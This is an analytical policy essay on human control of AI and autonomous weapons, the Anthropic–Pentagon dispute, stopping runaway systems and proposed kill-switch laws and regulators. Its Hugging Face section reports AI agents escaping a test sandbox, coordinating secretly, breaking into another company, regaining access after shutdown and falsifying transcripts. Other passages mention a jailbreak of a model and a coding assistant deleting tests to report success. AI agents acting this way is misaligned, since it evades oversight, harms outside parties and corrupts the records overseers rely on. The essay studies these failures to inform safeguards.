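The memorandum says the update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Having a person on the loop could meet that definition, and so might having someone only review results afterwards. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to any revision that would shorten testing or reduce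 commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego (2026)). The same month, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

Other military guidance has already moved towards supervision. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes a human in the loop who initiates actions in current practice, and future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that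 the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine gives AI this larger role in future systems.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that teaches those principles was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Some projects were at an early stage,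 and ten are too few to represent the rest, but the findings are a bad sign for a policy that may rely more on monitoring.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to build many more uncrewed weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' drone programmes together. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations to begin. The command will add to the number of weapons that people have to review and supervise, though it need not weaken human control.

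### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies a weapon's software may also want a say in how armed forces use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought contract terms barring the military from using its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Hegseth insisted the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful.

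Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about fully autonomous weapons than about who should set limits on their use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough for them. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but the department refused to let a supplier write that limit into its contract.

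Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. Government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic replied that it could not switch off or change a model already running on the military's classified systems.

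On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to show the measures were illegal retaliation for its public statements. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under a different procurement law while it considered the company's challenge. Neither court decided whether a supplier may limit how the military uses AI.

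Trump's June memorandum took the Pentagon's side on that question. It directs agencies to use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

Democratic accountability favours the Pentagon, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A commander also should not have to worry during a battle that a supplier will withdraw its software. But the elected government's authority over its weapons does not oblige a company to sell it one. The Pentagon's promise to stay within the law also offers limited protection, because no American law generally bans fully autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. Anthropic's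 limit would have held even if the directive had changed, but it would have covered only Anthropic's products. The Pentagon could have bought a model from a supplier with fewer restrictions.

### The UN talks

A treaty could set limits that neither a supplier nor a defence ministry could change alone. Countries have been discussing one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

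The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Before the conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. The conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible, but the states did not commit to negotiating one. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

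About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use on both sides, among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced organizers to cancel several formal meetings.

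Supporters of a treaty doubt that machines can make the judgements the laws of war require, and worry that nobody will be held responsible for their mistakes. The UN human rights office also warned before the conference that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. In earlier rounds, Russia and the United States argued that existing law was sufficient. American officials have added that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians.

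The opponents are right that existing law applies. An attacker must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But those rules do not specify at which step of an attack a person has to act or how long a weapon may search for targets by itself, and the ICRC's limits would fill these gaps.

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of them do not belong to the convention, which has only 128 members. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, and InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. Governments produced treaties this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States,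 Russia and China joined neither. In 2025 five European countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatise them and bind most countries, but it probably would not bind those that make the most advanced weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers that oppose binding rules for other weapons have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear ones. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public commitment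 by then.

Biden's agreement with Xi mentions only the decision, while the American promise of 2022 also covers the information that reaches a president. A president who must respond within minutes to a warning of incoming missiles could, like the Patriot crew, have full authority to decide but little evidence beyond what a machine has produced. Human control of the launch order would not protect against a false warning unless someone could check the warning in time. None of these statements is a treaty or provides for inspections, so other governments cannot verify that anyone is keeping to them.

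## Can people stop a system that is already acting?

A president who doubts a missile warning can decline to launch. But once a machine is acting, it continues unless someone interrupts it. "The Off-Switch Game" analyzes when a machine would have a reason to let a person do that. People can also fail to stop a machine that does not resist.

### What a stop requires

First, somebody has to notice that the system is doing something wrong and decide that this justifies interrupting it. That person then needs the authority to stop it, or a quick way to reach someone who has it, and a technical means of stopping every running copy. Stopping the system prevents harm only if people complete these steps before it does the damage. A bank that spots a fault in its loan program on Monday and suspends the program on Friday has already sent out most of a week's wrongful refusals.

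The technical means of stopping a system is especially hard to guarantee for AI models, because they are easy to copy. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which people can store in ordinary files. If a company keeps those files on its own servers and sells access over the internet, it can cut off every user by shutting the servers down. If it publishes the files, each download is a complete copy that works without the company. The company can take the files off its website, but it does not know where all the copies are and cannot delete them. A built-in off switch would not help much, because anyone with the weights can run them in software without the switch. People also alter published weights and share the results under new names.

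Leaking a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them. In early 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. To stop a published model, a government would have to target the computers that run it. This might work for the largest models, which need expensive hardware that few organisations own, but not for a model that runs on a laptop. Most published models could have been reliably stopped only before release.

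### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it did not stop its software in time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in its order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that this old code used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the code afterwards. On 1 August a new type of order activated the old code, which kept sending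 orders because it could not detect when an order was complete.

From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw many unexplained positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. They could not quickly work out where the positions were coming from.

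Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. In about 45 minutes the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute the program ran.

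Knight presumably had the authority and the technical means to disconnect its own program from the exchanges. But the SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, someone would have had to decide to cut off customers before knowing what was wrong. Staff understandably tried to repair the program first, but this proved very expensive.

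### Limits that people set in advance

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its market access rule. The 2010 rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. People choose the limits when they have time to think, and software enforces them faster than anyone could react.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a working limit would have stopped the program in about a second, before anyone understood the fault.

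Stock exchanges apply a similar idea to the whole market. For most of the trading day, American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Regulators introduced these "circuit breakers" after the crash of October 1987, and the breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. The halts are automatic, so people can wait until trading has stopped to judge whether investors are panicking or responding sensibly to bad news.

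A market-wide circuit breaker would not have stopped Knight, whose orders sharply moved the prices of individual shares but moved the whole market by far less than 7%. A circuit breaker responds only to what its designers chose to measure, and it can also change people's behaviour. China suspended its circuit breaker in January 2016 after four trading days, because the breaker had closed the market early on two of them and Chinese regulators concluded that investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped.

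A company running AI agents could limit how many run at once, how much they spend or which outside computers they contact, and have software pause them if they exceed a limit. But unexpected behaviour is harder to measure than a falling share price, and the limits have to work even against agents that try to evade them.

### Who could have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve their test tasks, though no human had told them to do either.

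About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These estimates come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its summary in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

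| Date in 2026 | What people knew | Who could stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI, which let its training and testing continue |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | OpenAI, whose on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
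| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, which had crashed | OpenAI, which took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | OpenAI; Hugging Face could only defend its own systems |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
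| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI, which stopped the test |

OpenAI had the authority to stop the tests throughout, but the people who noticed the problem were not always the ones making decisions. On 27 June, its responders knew about a message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the crash did not know that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

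The decision may have been harder because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. After the crash, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and removed the credentials they had shared, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Knight had also responded too narrowly to an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed the system involved without considering whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

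As far as the published accounts show, nobody deliberately stopped the attack while it was under way. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to stop the agents, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers.

After OpenAI decided to act, it still needed time to find every copy, even though only a few of its own staff had been using the main model. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Stopping an agent also does not remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

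The account of who knew what at OpenAI comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company, but their review did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The researchers had so much material that they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. The original agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which is a problem for any overseer who depends on such records to notice trouble.

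In June the test continued although nobody had shown that it was safe. When an alert is of the most severe kind, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, so pausing a system could take about an hour. A pause that fast could have limited the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. It would have been too slow at Knight. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement after studying what the agents had done, and a future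 incident may look different.

### An export rule as an off switch

A month before the attack, the US government had stopped two AI models with a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a new general-purpose model from Anthropic. Users could then get it to find security flaws and show how to exploit them. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the action to 12 June.

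The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic made the models available again.

The order worked because Anthropic could cut off its users. It would have done little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Export law was also a poor fit for the danger, since the flaw was just as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the order and left the models available to every American. Because it could not, American customers lost access too, although the order did not apply to them.

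### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. The bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would create a more direct power. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it.

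The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer at Reed Smith says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies will reach that figure.

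If the revenue test applies to each model separately, it could exempt the newest ones, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close this gap when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law. A company that only publishes a model's weights might also be exempt, because the bill refers to systems that companies offer through an interface, a hosted service or something similar.

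Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
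- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, they may order the company to slow, suspend or shut down the system, but must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records for investigators, and DHS must verify that it has obeyed the order. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaching the law's ordinary duties and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, though it is unclear whether these fines would deter the largest companies.

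### Would the bill have covered the summer's incidents?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the export controls on Anthropic's models, but the draft text doesn't clearly cover either case.

| What the bill requires | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers the model to others | No for the main model, yes for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |
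| It earned $500 million from the model the year before | No for the main model, doubtful for GPT-5.6 Sol | Doubtful, because the model was new |
| A covered incident occurred outside testing | Disputable, because it began in a test | Probably not |

The exemption for testing is useful because companies might test less if each bad result could bring a shutdown order. Testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour so that companies can correct it before release. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. DHS could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's servers, especially since the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their test tasks, and that the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

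Even if DHS won that argument, an order might not have applied to the main model. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model, which OpenAI did not offer to anyone else. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reporting deadline would not have prevented the attack either. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

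Congress could end the testing exemption once a system affects people or computers outside the test. It could also cover models that companies use only internally, and require companies to report escapes within hours. These changes would help only if the company recognised that an escape had happened.

Fable 5 presents a different problem because Amazon's researchers showed that people could misuse it, not that it was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The bill allows an emergency order only after a covered incident has occurred, so discovering a dangerous weakness would probably not be enough. Even with the bill in force, the government might have had to use export law again.

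### How much power should the Secretary have?

The bill may be too narrow for these two incidents and still give the Secretary too much power in others. "Loss of control" could fairly be called vague. The category for deaths and economic damage sets a minimum amount of harm, but the one for loss of control does not. Its definition lists serious examples, such as a system subverting its own monitoring, but is not limited to them. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that it can report success is arguably pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. If the definition is read broadly, the Secretary could find a reason to shut down almost any widely used model.

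A Secretary could use that discretion against a company the government disliked. The court's preliminary finding of likely retaliation in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a realistic concern. Shutdown orders could also harm people who rely on a model for their work. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this risk to business continuity. DHS would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules on shutdown capability, but the draft does not expressly repeat this duty for emergency orders.

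The draft bill includes some safeguards. An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary must report it to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. But the official who issued the order is the first to review it, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

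Congress could limit the Secretary's discretion by borrowing from stock-market circuit breakers. People can accept these without much trust in whoever runs the exchange, because the trigger is precise and the shorter halts end automatically. Loss of control can't be measured as a percentage, but Congress could require the Secretary to have evidence that investigators can check, such as evidence that a system disabled its monitoring or entered computers without permission. The Secretary could also be required to give written reasons and use the least disruptive measure likely to work, such as blocking one capability instead of the whole model.

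The most useful change would be a time limit. The Secretary could act alone for, say, 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. A mistaken three-day shutdown would cost about $4 million in sales for a model that only just meets the bill's revenue threshold, and much more for the most popular models. Some users would also suffer losses. But a short order would let officials act before they fully understood what was happening, without letting them keep a company's product off the market on suspicion alone.

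## What would a public regulator for robots and AI look like?

The AI Kill Switch Act would give an existing department an emergency power for use after an incident. Other proposals would create a permanent regulator that could act earlier. Some of these regulators would only give advice, while others could forbid a company to train a model.

In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed an advisory commission in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, published by Brookings. In 2016 the lawyer Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. The European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, called for a European agency. The same year another lawyer, Andrew Tutt, published "An FDA for Algorithms", named after the US Food and Drug Administration.

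Two more proposals came in September 2026. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, outlined a new federal commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays the act's main terms from a CNBC report.

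In the table, a dash marks a point that a proposal leaves open or barely develops.

| Proposal | Scope | Powers | Leadership | Funding | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo, 2014 | Robots, and AI that acts on the world | Advise and fund research | A small expert staff | Federal budget | Little to review, because it would give no orders |
| Scherer, 2016 | AI for sale or commercial use | Certify systems, which lowers their makers' liability | Separate policy and certification branches | — | Courts decide injury claims |
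| European Parliament, 2017 | Robots and AI in the EU | Advise, monitor and perhaps keep a register | Regulators and outside experts | "A proper budget" | — |
| Tutt, 2017 | Complex or dangerous algorithms | Set standards, require disclosure and approve the riskiest before sale | — | — | — |
| Sunstein, 2026 | AI companies | Make rules, investigate, fine and issue emergency orders; perhaps license | Five members, one of them the chair | Perhaps AI companies | Yes for rules and fines, probably for emergency orders |
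| Khanna, 2026 | The most capable AI models, and advanced chips | License training and deployment, audit and set standards | — | — | — |

### Two bodies that would only advise

Calo's argument starts with reports from Toyota drivers that their cars had accelerated unexpectedly, which some experts blamed on the software. The road safety regulator lacked the expertise to check, so it asked NASA, whose engineers found no electronic cause. The transport secretary announced the result in February 2011. Calo doubted that the government could call in NASA every time a machine went wrong. A single outside investigation may also fail to settle the question. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that the car's throttle software was defective.

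Lack of expertise also produces bad laws. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011 and defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which AI replaced a human operator in any way. That covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, so the state had to replace the definition.

Calo wanted a small commission of engineers, lawyers and policy experts. It would advise federal agencies and lawmakers at every level, send courts its views in cases about complex software, and pay for basic research. It would not make rules, at least at first. Calo thought a general enforcement regime would be highly undesirable while the technology was so new, though he hoped the commission could become the core of a later regulator.

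An adviser can prevent mistakes that come from ignorance, such as Nevada's. It can do much less about a company that understands a risk and accepts it. A body that promotes robotics would also have a conflict of interest if it later had to regulate the field. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

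Congress never created Calo's commission. The nearest equivalent is a centre in the Commerce Department that tests AI models and publishes voluntary guidance. Congress had still not formally authorised the centre in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The European Parliament had a similar body in mind, with a more ambitious purpose. In its resolution, Parliament said it was essential to "guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Taken literally, this might rule out a braking system that acts before the driver can. The clause on surgical robots is more precise, requiring that a human surgeon always plan the treatment and make the final decision to carry it out.

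An annex to the resolution contains a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers. Its first principle is beneficence, meaning that robots should act in the best interests of humans. The annex also sets out "licences", under which designers should build in kill switches and users may not modify a robot to serve as a weapon. But nobody would issue these licences or be able to revoke them.

The agency would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, monitor how people use robots, and recommend rules. It might also run an EU register of advanced robots. The European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, only to "consider" such an agency, and acknowledged that it would cost money.

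The Commission did not propose one. Much of the public argument was about a different passage, which suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on national authorities and an AI Office inside the Commission.

### Certificates and approvals

Scherer wanted his agency to ensure that AI was safe, secure, susceptible to human control and aligned with human interests. It would certify systems that met its standards, but it could not ban the others. A company that sold an uncertified system would face much heavier liability if it hurt someone.

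Suppose a robot that lifts patients out of bed injures one of them. If the agency has certified the robot, the patient must prove that the maker, seller or operator was negligent. If it hasn't, she only has to prove that the robot caused her injury, and she can recover the full amount from any one of them. If the robots injure ten patients a year, each with a claim worth $200,000, and only three could prove negligence, the companies would owe $2 million a year without certification and $600,000 with it. Certification would therefore be worth up to $1.4 million a year to them.

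This gives companies a reason to seek approval without forcing anyone to wait for it. But the saving comes at the expense of the other seven patients, who would receive nothing. Liability also works poorly against very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Congress did not adopt the plan, though proposals for private auditors have revived the idea of rewarding certification with lighter liability.

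Tutt thought that lawsuits would come too late and that courts would struggle to judge complicated algorithms one case at a time. His agency would sort algorithms by how predictable they were, on a provisional scale that ended with programs capable of improving themselves. It could require only disclosure for most of them, but the most dangerous would need approval before sale, as new drugs do. The drug regulation he used as a model had grown in response to disasters. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed about 100 Americans, Congress required companies to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, it also required them to show that the drugs worked.

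No general regulator for robots and AI exists. In medicine, the FDA regulates devices that use AI and has authorised more than 1,000 of them.

### A commission or a licensing agency

Sunstein's sixteen short notes describe a commission with most of the usual powers of a federal regulator. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make binding rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of being set up. Sunstein prefers five members to a single head, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. He leaves open whether the commission should license AI systems, the choice that would matter most to companies. He calls the notes tentative, and no bill has turned them into legislation.

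Khanna's plan is much stricter. It would ban models that carry out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside these companies and report directly to the agency. The companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

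A licence required only for release would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Licensing the training stage could close that gap. Auditors inside the company might also have learned of the agents' message board in June and had a reason to tell someone outside.

The criminal penalties need more careful drafting. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to those who "knowingly" deploy an unauthorised system. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes wording from CNBC in which "knowingly" seems to qualify only the second offence. On that reading, an engineer who switched off a faulty logging program during an outage could be prosecuted, which might make staff slower to act in an emergency.

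As of 29 September, Khanna had shared a summary but had not introduced the bill. A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

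The elections of November 2026 improved these bills' chances, but probably not enough for them to become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. President Trump said in September that AI companies would police each other, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

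### Turning "benevolent use" into a legal duty

People who call for a robot regulator often give it a broad aim, such as ensuring "benevolent use". Almost everyone can agree on this aim because it settles so few disputes. Suppose a care home wants its lifting robot to keep a confused patient in bed at night so that she does not fall. The home can say that the robot acts in her best interests, which satisfies the principle of beneficence in the European Parliament's code. But the patient wants to get up, and the same code protects her right to make an uncoerced decision about how she deals with robots. The code does not specify which principle should prevail.

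A regulator needs instructions that would decide such a case. A short mandate for care robots might read:

1. *Forbidden uses.* No one may use a robot to restrain a person unless a qualified carer has approved that restraint for that person. No one may use a robot whose stop control has been disabled.
2. *Safety standard.* A robot must cause no more than one serious injury in every 100,000 lifts.
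3. *Burden of proof.* The maker must show, with evidence that an independent tester can reproduce, that the robot meets the standard. If the evidence is inconclusive, the agency must refuse a licence.
4. *Costs and benefits.* The agency may require further safeguards if their benefits justify their costs. It may not relax the safety standard to save money.

The first clause requires a person to be involved in decisions about restraint but lets the robot lift patients by itself. Khanna's ban on models that alter their own shutdown controls is the same type of rule. Such prohibitions are easy to understand and need little case-by-case analysis, but they cover only the dangers their drafters thought of.

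The third clause requires the maker to prove that a robot is safe, so a robot whose safety is unknown can't be sold. To be 95% confident that a robot meets the standard, a maker would need about 300,000 test lifts without a serious injury. A hundred robots, each lifting weighted dummies 100 times a day, could complete them in a month. If the agency instead had to prove that the robot was unsafe, the robot would be on sale in the meantime, and the evidence would come from injuries to patients.

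The fourth clause follows nuclear law. The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, but it may when it asks for more than that. Sunstein suggests that his proposed commission should generally have to consider costs and benefits, and that Congress should say so in a sentence or two.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, assessors would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion a year but had a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that killed 100,000 people, an average of 1,000 deaths a year. American agencies commonly value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the expected loss would be $13 billion a year. The model would pass, although few people would accept a 1% annual chance of such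 a disaster. A fixed limit on the risk, like the second clause of the care-robot mandate, would keep the model from passing.

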